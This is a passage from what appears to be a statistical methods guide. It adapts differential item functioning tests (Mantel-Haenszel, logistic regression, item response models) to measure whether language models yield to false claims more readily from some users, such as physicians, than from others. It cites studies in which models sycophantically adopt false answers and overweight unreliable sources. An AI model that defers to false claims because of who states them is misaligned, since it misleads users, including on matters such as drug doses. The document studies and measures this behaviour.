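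The result can depend on which score is used for matching. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* matched models on a single score for the whole benchmark and found 13 items that distinguished OpenAI's models from Anthropic's. When it matched them separately within three types of request, only one item remained. The single score may have combined several tendencies, which would make the 13-item result misleading. But the narrower scores are calculated from the same items being tested, so they may have hidden real differences between the developers.

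### Who counts as the examinee

Each examinee has a total score. On a school test, the examinee is a pupil, who answers every question and is in one group. In a deference experiment, the examinee can be a repeated run of one model, a persona (a described user who makes all the claims), or a whole model.

Runs are the easiest examinees to produce, and the invented example used them. However, each claim normally gets a fresh conversation, so the replies in a run are unconnected, and a researcher could shuffle them between runs without losing anything. Runs also seem to have no lasting traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports its most extreme case for openness, a personality trait. Repeating a test with identical settings did not reproduce a model's small departures from its own average (a correlation of 0.01), whereas repeating it with the same persona did (0.61).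 Matching runs on their totals still removes a general preference, as the arithmetic shows, but it does not pair examinees who are alike in any lasting way.

More runs also cannot make the conclusion more general. A thousand runs that all begin "As a physician" measure the effect of that phrase on that model very precisely, but not the effect of presenting a physician in other ways. *GYROval* (2026) warns against counting repeated answers as independent evidence and gives a formula for how much information is lost to repetition. For example, if a model answers each of 100 questions 20 times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5 (all invented figures), the 2,000 answers carry about as much information about the average as 190 independent ones.

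Personas allow a broader conclusion. A researcher might write 100 descriptions of physicians, varying in age, specialty and manner, and 100 of laypeople, and have each person make every claim. A persona's total then reflects how much that person persuades the model, so matching personas on their totals could pair an unusually persuasive layperson with an average physician. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) used personas to study cultural values, with 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched on age and gender. The researchers asked each question 30 times but treated the matched personas as the units of evidence, because the repeated answers were nearly identical. Their model returns probabilities instead of text, so its answers probably vary less between repeats than a chatbot's would.

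Such results concern descriptions of people and may not apply to real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models answer a survey as 30 real respondents. Nearly all the variation came from the personas, since 20 answers for the same persona hardly differed, but the models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the real respondents. The models in that study imitated people, while in a deference experiment they reply to them, so the low correlation may matter less. It is still a reason not to treat 100 invented physicians as a sample of the profession.

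Treating each model as an examinee would support a conclusion about language models in general. Models differ from one another in stable ways. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm personal choices, such as a name for a cat. The models most swayed by an added "right?" under one wording of the question also tended to be the most swayed under two others (correlations of 0.79 and 0.56). But it is hard to say what population the tested models represent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which treats each model as an individual, leaves open what a sample of language models would look like. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they are not independent. According to *GYROval*, with only 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

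In an audit of one model, personas are probably the best examinees, and repeated runs can measure each persona's yield rates more precisely. Auditors of many models can do this for each model first and then check how far the results agree.

### The same claim under both cues

School testers cannot change a pupil's group, so they have to compare different pupils, who may also differ in ability. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that test answers alone cannot separate a difference in ability from a difference in how the questions work for each group. If girls do better on six questions out of ten, they may be more able and face four questions that disadvantage them, or they may be equally able and face six that favour them. To decide between such explanations, testers usually assume that most questions are fair.

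In a deference experiment, the researcher can change the cue and keep everything else the same. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, argue that sycophancy is counterfactual by definition, because calling a reply sycophantic implies that the model would have answered differently if the user had taken another view. They therefore test pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user leans towards an answer or away from it. Unequal deference is also counterfactual, but the user's view stays fixed and the identity changes. The model starts each conversation afresh, so it does not remember the question from an earlier trial.

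This removes most of the ambiguity that school testers face. With enough paired trials, researchers can tell if the physician's title makes the model yield more often on six claims and has no effect on the other four. They can then choose to describe that result as a general preference with four exceptions or as six special cases.

The two cues should be compared with each other, because a prompt without a cue is not neutral. Asseri and Asseri found that when the prompt described no respondent, the model's answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi ones. A model may likewise assume something about a user's job when the prompt doesn't mention it. Parikh shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1, 1.4 or 17.0 percentage points relative to a neutral question, depending on how the neutral question was worded.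 Under all three wordings, the more tentative "maybe?" drew 20.6 to 29.6 points more agreement than "right?", and the difference was in the same direction for nearly every model.

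## The Mantel-Haenszel test

A researcher first matches trials on something the user cue cannot change, such as the claim or its baseline yield rate. The Mantel-Haenszel test then combines the matched comparisons into one result using simple arithmetic. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the test in 1959 for studies of disease.

Statisticians call each matched set a stratum. In the invented example below, a researcher sorts false claims into three strata by baseline yield rate (low, medium and high) and runs 100 trials per cue in each stratum.

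### Combining the strata

For each stratum, the researcher counts four kinds of trial.

| | Yields | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Physician cue | a | b |
| Layperson cue | c | d |

The odds ratio within a stratum is ad/bc. If n is the number of trials in the stratum and Σ means adding over all strata, the common odds ratio is

Σ(ad/n) ÷ Σ(bc/n)

| Baseline yield rate | Layperson yields | Physician yields | Odds ratio | ad/n | bc/n |
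|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.11 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Medium | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 2.15 | 14.00 | 6.50 |
| High | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 2.00 | 15.00 | 7.50 |
| Sum | 85 of 300 | 120 of 300 | | 33.75 | 16.25 |

The common odds ratio is 33.75/16.25, or about 2.08. It is the average of the three strata's odds ratios, weighted by bc/n. The low stratum has only 14% of the weight because it has too few yields to give much information about the ratio.

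A chi-square statistic tests whether chance could explain the result. If the cue made no difference, physicians would receive about half of the yields in each stratum, because half of the trials are theirs. That would be 7.5, 27.5 and 67.5 yields, or 102.5 in total, compared with the 120 they actually received. The statistic compares this excess with the amount of random variation to expect:

χ² = (|Σa − ΣE| − ½)² ÷ ΣV

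Here E = (a+b)(a+c)/n is the expected number of physician yields in a stratum, and V = (a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)/[n²(n−1)] is its variance. The ½ is a continuity correction, which allows for counts being whole numbers. The variances add up to 24.53, so the statistic is 17²/24.53, or about 11.8. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a value this high about six times in 10,000. However, repeated replies to the same claim are not independent.

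The researcher uses these strata to answer the overall question. To look for exceptional claims, the researcher applies the same formulas to one claim at a time, with strata based on total yields.

### The testing scale and its sign

School testers usually multiply the natural logarithm of the common odds ratio by 2.35, which here gives 1.72. This converts it to "delta" units, which ETS uses to express the difficulty of questions. A delta unit is a quarter of a standard deviation on a normal curve. One standard deviation corresponds to about 1.7 on the log-odds scale, so one unit of log-odds equals 4/1.7, or about 2.35, delta units.

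The sign is easy to get wrong. ETS divides the reference group's odds by the focal group's and puts a minus sign before the 2.35, so a positive value means that members of the focal group gave the right answer more often than matched members of the reference group. In the example, the layperson is the reference group and the physician is the focal group. The formula above divides the focal group's odds by the reference group's, so it gives the same value as the ETS version without the minus sign. A positive value here means the model yields more to the physician, who therefore receives worse answers.

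Software documentation can be confusing about which group an odds ratio favours. The manual page for *difmh*, a command in the statistics program Stata, gives a formula in which a ratio above 1 favours the reference group, but the text describes such a ratio as favouring the focal group. It is safest to run any such program first on made-up data in which the favoured group is obvious.

The ETS categories depend on statistical significance as well as effect size (Michaelides, 2008, *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*).

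| Category | Size on the testing scale, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, moderate | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but either below 1.5 or not significantly above 1 |
| C, large | At least 1.5 and significantly above 1 |

On the testing scale, a value of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, and a value of 1.5 corresponds to 1.89. The 1.72 in the example counts as large by size alone, but the full ETS rule puts the effect in category B because the value is not significantly above 1. With the variance formula in the Stata manual, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 2.68, or from 1.38 to 3.12 as an odds ratio. Twice as many trials with the same yield rates would move the effect to category C.

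The size condition matters because very large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests with 10,000 candidates per group and a few strongly unequal questions. In one of these simulations, 36% of the questions with no built-in difference still came out as significant, but all of them fell into the negligible category. Trials with a language model are cheap, so a deference experiment can easily reach samples this large.

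### Why pooling shrinks the odds ratio

A researcher who ignored the strata would compare 120 yields in 300 physician trials with 85 in 300 layperson trials. The odds ratio would be 1.69, lower than in any of the three strata. On the testing scale it would be 1.23, so the effect would drop from large to moderate.

The difference comes from averaging rates across strata, which can shrink the odds ratio even when it is the same in every stratum. Suppose a title raises the yield rate from 10% to 50% on unpersuasive claims and from 50% to 90% on persuasive ones. The odds ratio is 9 in both cases. With equal numbers of each kind, the average rate rises from 30% to 70%, an odds ratio of only 5.4. The gap is 40 percentage points in all three comparisons, but a 40-point gap gives a smaller odds ratio around the middle of the scale than nearer either end. Confounding cannot explain the difference,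 because each cue has 100 trials in every stratum, so both users made the same mix of claims.

Kenah (2025), in *Rothman diagrams*, uses geometry to explain why pooling strata can pull the odds ratio toward 1. Each stratum is a point on a graph, with the yield rate for laypeople on the horizontal axis and the rate for physicians on the vertical axis. The diagonal represents no difference. Points with the same odds ratio lie on a curve that bends away from the diagonal. If laypeople and physicians make the same mix of claims, the pooled result lies on the straight line between the strata, which is closer to the diagonal than the curve is. Points with the same percentage-point gap lie on a straight line, so pooling them leaves that gap unchanged.

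Kenah's example comes from a study of smoking and death over 20 years among women in Newcastle. A model with the same odds ratio of 1.54 for younger and older women gives an odds ratio of only 1.23 for a population split about evenly between the two groups. The drop is large because the older women were far more likely to die, whether or not they smoked. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) also shows that the shrinkage grows as baseline risks move further apart. In one of its examples, an odds ratio of 2.72 in each of two equal groups falls to about 2.2 when their baseline risks are 18% and 62%. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), an earlier paper on the same diagrams, this shrinkage can bring an odds ratio close to 1 but never past it. It therefore cannot turn a preference for physicians into a preference for laypeople.

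Two experiments could thus show the same effect on every claim but different pooled odds ratios, just because one used a wider range of claims. The percentage-point gap does not have this problem. In the main example, the gaps in the three strata are 5, 15 and 15 points, and their average, 11.7, equals the pooled gap.

Pooling can also create a spurious effect when the two users make different mixes of claims. In the earlier invented test, the physician's profile led the researcher to keep more hard questions, and the pooled odds ratio was 1.8. When easy and hard questions are treated as separate strata, the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

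### One answer per cue

The closest possible matching treats each item as its own stratum. If a researcher gives a model 500 items once under each cue, each of the 500 tables contains only two replies.

| Model yields to | Number of items | ad/n for each | bc/n for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both users or neither | 445 | 0 | 0 |
| The physician only | 40 | ½ | 0 |
| The layperson only | 15 | 0 | ½ |

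The common odds ratio is (40 × ½) ÷ (15 × ½) = 40/15, or about 2.67. The halves cancel, so the researcher only has to count the discordant pairs, which are the items on which the replies differ. The chi-square simplifies to (|40 − 15| − 1)²/(40 + 15), or about 10.5. This is McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

The other 445 items do not affect the ratio. If the model yielded to both users on ten of them, its yield rates would be 10% for physicians and 5% for laypeople. If it yielded to both on 400, the rates would be 88% and 83%, also a gap of five percentage points. The matched odds ratio is 2.67 in both cases, but the pooled odds ratio would be 2.11 in the first and 1.50 in the second.

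Some items would produce different replies even if the researcher ran the same prompt twice, so the 40 items also can't be read as a list of the claims on which the physician's title matters. The imbalance between 40 and 15 is still evidence of an overall preference, because chance should produce such differences about equally in both directions. To find out which claims the title affects, the researcher would have to repeat each item many times under both cues.

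### Where the test breaks down

The common odds ratio is a good summary only when the cue has a similar effect in every stratum. Suppose a physician's title raises the yield rate from 20% to 40% on unpersuasive claims but lowers it from 80% to 60% on persuasive ones, with 100 trials per cue for each kind of claim. The separate odds ratios are 2.67 and 0.375, but the common odds ratio is 1 and the test detects no effect.

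The test is formally a test for uniform DIF, where the effect is constant across strata. It can sometimes detect non-uniform DIF too, according to *DIF*, the introduction to the subject in Stata's manual. It would do so if, for example, the rise in one stratum were much bigger than the fall in another. In *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*, Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014) found in simulations that it detected uniform DIF more reliably than a test based on item response theory.

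Researchers should therefore always report the odds ratio for each stratum too. They can add a Breslow-Day test, which checks whether the odds ratios differ between strata by more than chance would explain. *Detection of Differential Item Functioning* compared three rules that combine the two tests and found that all three performed satisfactorily. In the main example, the odds ratios are 2.11, 2.15 and 2.00, so one number represents them well. If the effect changes with the model's confidence, researchers can use logistic regression to describe how.

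Wide strata cause a different problem when physicians and laypeople make different claims, as in records of real conversations. Suppose one stratum combines claims with baseline yield rates of 5% and 20%, and the cue has no effect. If 80 of the physicians' 100 claims have the 20% rate, compared with 20 of the laypeople's 100, the model will yield to physicians about 17 times and to laypeople about 8 times. The odds ratio is 2.36, which would count as large, even though the model treats both groups alike.

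Narrower strata reduce this error but leave fewer trials in each stratum. School testers face the same choice. *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined* describes "thin matching", which uses a separate table for every possible test score. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) instead sorted pupils into ten broad ability levels. An experiment that attaches each cue to the same claims equally often avoids the problem, although wide strata will still shrink the odds ratio somewhat.

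A stratum contributes nothing if ad and bc are both zero. This happens when the model never yields under either cue, when it always yields under both, and when the stratum has trials with only one of the cues, which is likely in records of real conversations. A stratum where the model yields under one cue but never under the other still counts. But if it is the same cue in every stratum, one of the two sums is zero and the odds ratio is either zero or infinite.

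Because of this, a large number of trials can yield little useful data. The paired example has 1,000 replies, but its odds ratio depends on only 55 items. When a model rarely accepts false claims, a researcher needs more trials to find out whether it resists them equally with all users.

### Do school cut-offs suit rare yielding?

The table shows how far the yield rate for physicians would have to rise to reach each cut-off.

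| Yield rate with laypeople | Physician rate at "moderate" | Physician rate at "large" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 7% | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 65.4% |

The yield rates in the middle two rows are close to the averages that Ping and colleagues found for claims in first messages and in follow-up challenges. A "large" effect would be a gap of about two percentage points in one of these rows and five in the other. At a layperson yield rate of 50%, it would be a gap of 15 points.

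Large effects are also rare on school tests, partly because test makers try to write questions that avoid them. Maeda and Lu examined about 42,000 questions from American state tests for differences between boys and girls. About 6% reached the cut-off for a moderate effect, and 1.2% reached the cut-off for a large one. In a deference experiment, nobody has written the false claims to make a model yield equally to all users, so there is no reason to expect large effects to be as rare.

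In June 2026, Cichrová and colleagues published revised cut-offs based on 1,008 simulated test designs, each run 1,000 times. They kept the Mantel-Haenszel cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 because this measure distinguished well between effects of different sizes and hardly depended on the number of candidates. They then adjusted the cut-offs for other measures to match. The table gives the moderate and large cut-offs for uniform DIF.

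| Measure | Earlier | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel, testing scale | 1 and 1.5 | Unchanged |
| Logistic regression odds ratio, testing scale | 1 and 1.5 | Unchanged |
| Average gap in proportions between matched groups | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.084 and 0.116 |
| SIBTEST (500 or more people per group) | 0.059 and 0.088 | 0.085 and 0.122 |
| Gain in a regression's explained variation (R²) | 0.035 and 0.07 | 0.010 and 0.021 |
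| Area between the groups' response curves | None | 0.426 and 0.638 |

The biggest correction is to the R² cut-offs. R² correctly classified only 27% of the simulated unequal questions with the earlier cut-offs and 63% with the new ones, compared with 59% for the Mantel-Haenszel measure. The R² cut-offs for non-uniform DIF are even lower, at 0.002 and 0.008.

The revision makes different measures agree more often, but it cannot establish how big a difference has to be before it matters, because the other cut-offs are still fitted to the old convention of 1 and 1.5. The measures also still disagree in some cases. In a health survey of about 180,000 adolescents, 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping more often than 11-year-olds with the same overall level of complaints. The revised cut-offs classify this difference as large on the Mantel-Haenszel scale, moderate by R² and negligible by the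 average gap in proportions.

Such conflicts are likely to be worse when yielding is rare. On most of the simulated questions, an average candidate had a roughly even chance of answering correctly. At that level, an odds ratio of 1.53 and a gap of eight to ten percentage points describe much the same effect, but not at a yield rate of 2.5%. In the paired example, the odds ratio of 2.67 is well above the cut-off for a large effect, but the gap of five percentage points was only just moderate under the earlier cut-offs for proportions and is negligible under the revised ones.

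Both labels are correct, since the odds ratio measures the relative difference and the gap measures how many more false claims the model accepts. A deference study should therefore report the yield rate for each cue along with any category. A rise from 1% to 1.9% means nine more false endorsements per 1,000 challenges, which hardly matters for claims about film trivia but could matter a great deal for claims about drug doses.

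## Logistic regression and effects that depend on the model's confidence

A physician's title might have a large effect on claims that a model rarely accepts and almost none on claims that it usually accepts. The Mantel-Haenszel test would average these effects into one odds ratio. Logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, can estimate how the effect changes from one kind of claim to another. Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed it for school tests in 1990. *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Mantel-Haenszel Procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) describes it as a generalisation of the model behind the Mantel-Haenszel test.

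The equation for two user cues is

log-odds of yielding = β0 + β1·match + β2·cue + β3·match·cue

Here "match" is the matching variable, and "cue" is 0 for a layperson and 1 for a physician. β0 and β1 describe how often the model yields to laypeople. β2 is the extra log-odds of yielding to physicians when the matching variable is zero, and β3 is how much that difference changes with each unit of the matching variable.

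As with the Mantel-Haenszel test, the researcher matches on the baseline yield rate to answer the overall question and on total yields to find exceptional claims. In logistic regression, the researcher expresses the baseline rate as log-odds.

In an invented example, the model yields to laypeople exactly as often as it does without any cue. If x is the baseline log-odds of yielding, the physician's title adds 0.8 − 0.3x to those log-odds.

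| Baseline log-odds (x) | Yield rate with laypeople | Effect of the title | Yield rate with physicians | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 1.7 | 21% | 5.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.8 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.2 | 90% | 1.2 |

The title has its largest effect, in log-odds, on the claims that the model otherwise resists best. β2 is 0.8 in this example, but only for claims with a baseline yield rate of 50%. If the researcher set the zero point of the matching variable at 4.7% instead, the same data would give a β2 of 1.7. β2 therefore can't be interpreted alone when β3 is not zero.

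### Testing for uniform and non-uniform effects

The effect of a cue is uniform if β3 is zero and β2 is not. It is non-uniform if β3 differs from zero. To tell these apart, the researcher fits three versions of the equation:

1. The matching variable, the cue and their product
2. The matching variable and the cue
3. The matching variable alone

Each extra term improves the fit at least slightly, if only by chance. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how well an equation fits the data. Comparing versions 1 and 2 tests for a non-uniform effect, and comparing versions 2 and 3 tests for a uniform one. In either comparison, if the extra term has no real effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Comparing versions 1 and 3 tests for both effects at once, and the corresponding threshold is 5.99.

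The Mantel-Haenszel test failed on an earlier example, in which the title raised the yield rate from 20% to 40% on unpersuasive claims and lowered it from 80% to 60% on persuasive ones. For the same example, logistic regression gives β2 = 0 and β3 ≈ −0.71. With 100 trials per cue for each kind of claim, the statistic for a non-uniform effect is 19.3, far above the threshold.

The manual page for Stata's *diflogistic*, a command that runs these tests, recommends using the uniform test only on questions that show no non-uniform effect. Its example compares 761 male and 739 female students on nine mathematics and science questions. Three questions show uniform DIF and one shows non-uniform DIF. The uniform test is also significant for that last question, but the manual does not count this result because a single average effect would misdescribe the question.

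Neither test shows how large an effect is or which group it favours. When the effect is uniform, multiplying β2 by 2.35 converts it to the testing scale used with the Mantel-Haenszel test. In the invented example, the same conversion gives 4.0, 1.9 and 0.5 at the three baselines, so the effect ranges from large to negligible and no single size category describes it.

The gain in R² can measure both uniform and non-uniform effects. Cichrová and colleagues trace its first cut-offs, 0.13 and 0.26, to general conventions for correlations. The revised cut-offs are far lower, so an effect reported as negligible in an early study may now count as large. Non-uniform effects were also harder to detect in their simulations, where logistic regression missed 47% of the questions with a built-in non-uniform effect, compared with 24% of those with a uniform one. Failing to find an interaction is therefore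 weak evidence that the cue has the same effect on every claim.

### What warranted deference predicts

Deference is warranted if the model defers no more than the claimant's reliability justifies. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, determines how much that is. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the person would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. On the log-odds scale, this adds a constant.

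Suppose a layperson's word has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a physician's has a ratio of 6.

| Belief in the claim beforehand | After a layperson asserts it | After a physician asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 30% | 46% | 72% |

A model that has to choose the more probable side should not change its answer for either user when it starts from 10%, and should change it only for the physician when it starts from 30%. That change can be warranted even if the claim turns out to be false. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that an update has to be judged by the support available at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer.

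If the matching variable is the model's prior belief in log-odds, these figures predict β1 = 1, β2 = log(6/2) ≈ 1.10, and β3 = 0. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) proves more generally that a Bayesian's final log-odds rise one for one with the prior log-odds, whatever the source.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) derives the likelihood ratio for a four-option question from the source's accuracy. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It then names a given option with probability r if that option is correct and (1 − r)/3 if another one is, so the ratio is 3r/(1 − r). A ratio of 2 corresponds to a source that is right 40% of the time, and a ratio of 6 to one that is right two-thirds of the time. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so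 its answer should not change the model's confidence in any option.

The constant holds only if the source is equally reliable on every claim and makes its errors at random. Suppose the physician is right two-thirds of the time, but nine out of ten of the physician's errors are the same popular misconception. The likelihood ratio for that misconception then drops from 6 to about 2.2. A medical title also means little on a question about tax law. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) makes the more general point that the proper weight of an expert label depends on how reliable such experts are on the task. A non-uniform effect can therefore be warranted if it follows real differences in reliability.

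A uniform effect can also be far too large. Guo and colleagues gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", replacing the professor in some trials with "my friend" or "my dog". When a model chose the option between 10% and 90% of the time without a hint, the hint shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount on average, as Bayes' rule predicts. But the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma, and the professor's opinion had an even larger effect.

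They then told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was.

| | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in log-odds from a source that is right 25% of the time | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| Increase in the shift as stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95% | 5.89 | 1.46 | 0.40 |

These models deferred far too much to unreliable sources and distinguished too little between reliable and unreliable ones. An audit that only compared two users would miss the excessive deference. Larger models may do better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found, without assuming that the models follow Bayes' rule, that four frontier models adopted false answers more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

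Kawada and Kellis found a different departure from Bayes' rule. They gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer. The models gave too little weight to their prior log-odds, between 0.20 and 0.65 when it should have been 1. This weight is the slope, and it was higher when a user proposed the answer than when a software tool reported it, so the source had a non-uniform effect. Guo and colleagues estimated slopes closer to 1, between 0.92 and 1.09, perhaps because they used multiple-choice questions and let the models reason before answering. Random error in the measured baseline also pulls β1 below 1, so a slope of 0.9 would not be good evidence against Bayesian updating.

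Extra deference can sometimes bring a model closer to the right degree of belief. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, then compared the models' final estimates with those the probabilities implied. Adding the user's opinion generally reduced the error when a model had revised its estimate too little, and increased it when the model had already revised too much. They regard the improvement as right for the wrong reason, which seems fair, since the user's opinion had only offset another mistake.

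### Why yes-or-no answers can mislead

A constant shift in belief can look like an effect that varies between claims when the model must choose one answer. With the likelihood ratios above, a model that always picks the more probable side defers to physicians when its prior belief in the claim is above 14%, and to laypeople when it is above 33%. The physician's title changes the answer only when the prior is between those two values. A regression on the answers would show a very large effect in that range and none outside it, even though the title adds 1.10 to the log-odds of every claim.

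Repeating the trials helps only if the model's answers vary, which they don't if it always picks the answer it considers more probable. If the model instead yields about as often as its degree of belief implies, the yield rate is a good measure of that belief.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) show in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* how much a yes-or-no measure can hide. They tested 56 models and compared versions with and without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions abandoned correct answers in 16.3% of cases, compared with 23.3% for the untuned versions, mainly because they favoured the correct answers more strongly to begin with. Pressure moved both versions about equally, relative to the spread of each model's own preferences. When the user offered a bribe for the wrong answer, tuning left the typical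 answer much further from reversal but lowered the reversal rate by only 0.7 percentage points, because it prevented 327 reversals and introduced 301 new ones.

Graded measures avoid much of this problem. With open-weight models, whose parameters are public, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly. They should check these probabilities against the model's stated decision, which can reverse while the probabilities still favour the original answer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* defines a mismatch rate for such cases.

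Researchers can also estimate probabilities by sampling. Guo and colleagues ran Qwen and Gemma 500 times per question under each main condition. If the model never picks the claimed answer, the log-odds are minus infinity, so they added 0.5 to each count. With only 20 runs, the corrected log-odds cannot fall below log(0.5/20.5), or −3.7. In their simulations, even with 500 runs, a constant effect seemed to shrink near the ends of the scale.

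A third method measures how strongly the model's wording supports a claim. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used judge models to estimate what a speaker would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, once based on the user's message and once based on the reply. It then converted both estimates to log-odds. The score is 100 times the slope from regressing the reply's log-odds on the user's, with a separate intercept for each of 349 claims. A score of 20 means that the reply's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's. In ordinary conversation, leading models' scores ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2.

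Their regression does not include the user's identity, but a researcher could add it:

log-odds of support = α + β·stance + γ·cue + δ·stance·cue

Here δ measures how much more closely replies follow a physician's stance than a layperson's. If β were 0.10 and δ were 0.15, replies would shift by 10% of a change in a layperson's stance and 25% of a change in a physician's. Botas and colleagues screened out messages that contained new evidence, but a professional title can itself be evidence, so some of δ might be warranted.

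Ordered logistic regression suits replies scored as holding, withdrawing or yielding, because it estimates the log-odds of reaching each step or a higher one. It can detect when a user's title makes a model abandon correct answers without adopting the user's claim. The simplest version assumes that the title has the same effect at both steps, and the researcher should check this assumption.

### Several cues and wordings

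Logistic regression can also separate the effects of role, source and certainty in the crossed design described earlier. Each cue gets its own term, and a product of two terms allows one cue to change the effect of another. In an invented example, a physician's title adds 0.4 to the log-odds of yielding, certainty adds 0.5, and the combination adds another 0.6.

| | Not sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|
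| Accountant | 10% | 15% |
| Physician | 14% | 33% |

The title multiplies the odds by 1.5 when the user is unsure and by 2.7 when the user is certain. Without the extra 0.6, the model would yield to the certain physician 21% of the time. The gap between the two roles would still be wider among certain users, at six percentage points instead of four, but the odds ratio would be 1.5 in both cases. Whether two cues interact can therefore depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or odds ratios.

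A cue with more than two versions needs several terms. To compare laypeople with nurses, medical students and physicians, the researcher adds one term for each of the three medical roles and tests the terms together against a threshold of 7.81. *Detecting differential item functioning using generalized logistic regression* (Svetina and Rutkowski, 2014) applies this kind of method to international school tests, which compare many countries at once.

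The regression can include wording in the same way. The prompts in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describe a source as 95% or 55% accurate, report the source's estimate in one of four wordings, and state the basis for the estimate in half of the cases. A deference experiment could add a professional title to this design. The product of title and wording would show whether the title's effect depends on the wording. The researcher could also compare the title's effect with that of stated accuracy. If the title added 0.8 to the log-odds and raising the stated accuracy from 55% to 95% added 1.6, the title's effect would be half as large.

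Repeated replies to the same claim are not independent, so Guo and colleagues gave each pairing of a question and a hinted answer its own random deviation from the average. Item response models also use this approach.

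## Item response models of yielding

Logistic regression needs a matching variable that the researcher has already measured, such as a baseline yield rate. An item response model estimates the matching variable from the replies. It assumes that each examinee has an underlying tendency to yield, the trait θ, and estimates θ together with the properties of each claim. The examinee is usually a language model, but it can also be a persona, in which case θ is how readily the model yields to that persona.

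The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, is

log-odds of yielding = θ − b

Here b is the claim's resistance, which school testers call difficulty. The two-parameter model adds the claim's discrimination, a:

log-odds of yielding = a(θ − b)

Plotting the probability of yielding against θ gives an S-shaped curve for each claim, rising from near 0% to near 100%. The curve crosses 50% where θ equals b, so a more resistant claim has a curve further to the right. The slope at that point is a/4, so higher discrimination makes the curve steeper there. The table compares two claims that both have a resistance of 1.

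| Tendency to yield (θ) | Yield rate if a = 1 | Yield rate if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 27% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |

Researchers already fit such models with language models as examinees, for example in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026). In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues studied how 61 configurations of 16 models respond to harmful requests in ten languages. The two-parameter version fitted their data better than the one-parameter version, but both gave nearly the same estimates of each configuration's safety (correlation 0.977). Estimating discrimination takes many examinees with different tendencies, so the one-parameter version is the safer choice with only five models, as in the medical experiment by Ping and colleagues.

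### Comparing the curves for two cues

A claim has no DIF if its curve is the same under both cues. The DIF is uniform if only the claim's resistance differs, and non-uniform if its discrimination differs. Lower resistance under the physician cue means the model accepts the claim more readily from physicians at the same θ.

The same change in resistance has a larger effect for a claim with higher discrimination (*a*). Cichrová and colleagues show that the effect on the testing scale is 2.35 times *a* times the change in resistance. A drop of 0.5 in resistance therefore gives an effect of about 0.6 if *a* is 0.5, 1.2 if *a* is 1, and 2.4 if *a* is 2. By size alone, these effects are negligible, moderate and large, respectively.

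Frederic Lord's test estimates the parameters separately for each group, puts both sets on a common scale and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind to compare students by gender and race. In a hypothetical example, a claim has a resistance of 1.2 with laypeople and 0.6 with physicians, each with a standard error of 0.15. The statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum of the squared standard errors, or 0.36/0.045 = 8, which is well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

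In the likelihood-ratio test, the researcher fits the model twice to the data from both groups together. The first fit gives the claim the same parameters under both cues, and the second lets them differ. The researcher then compares the two fits as in logistic regression.

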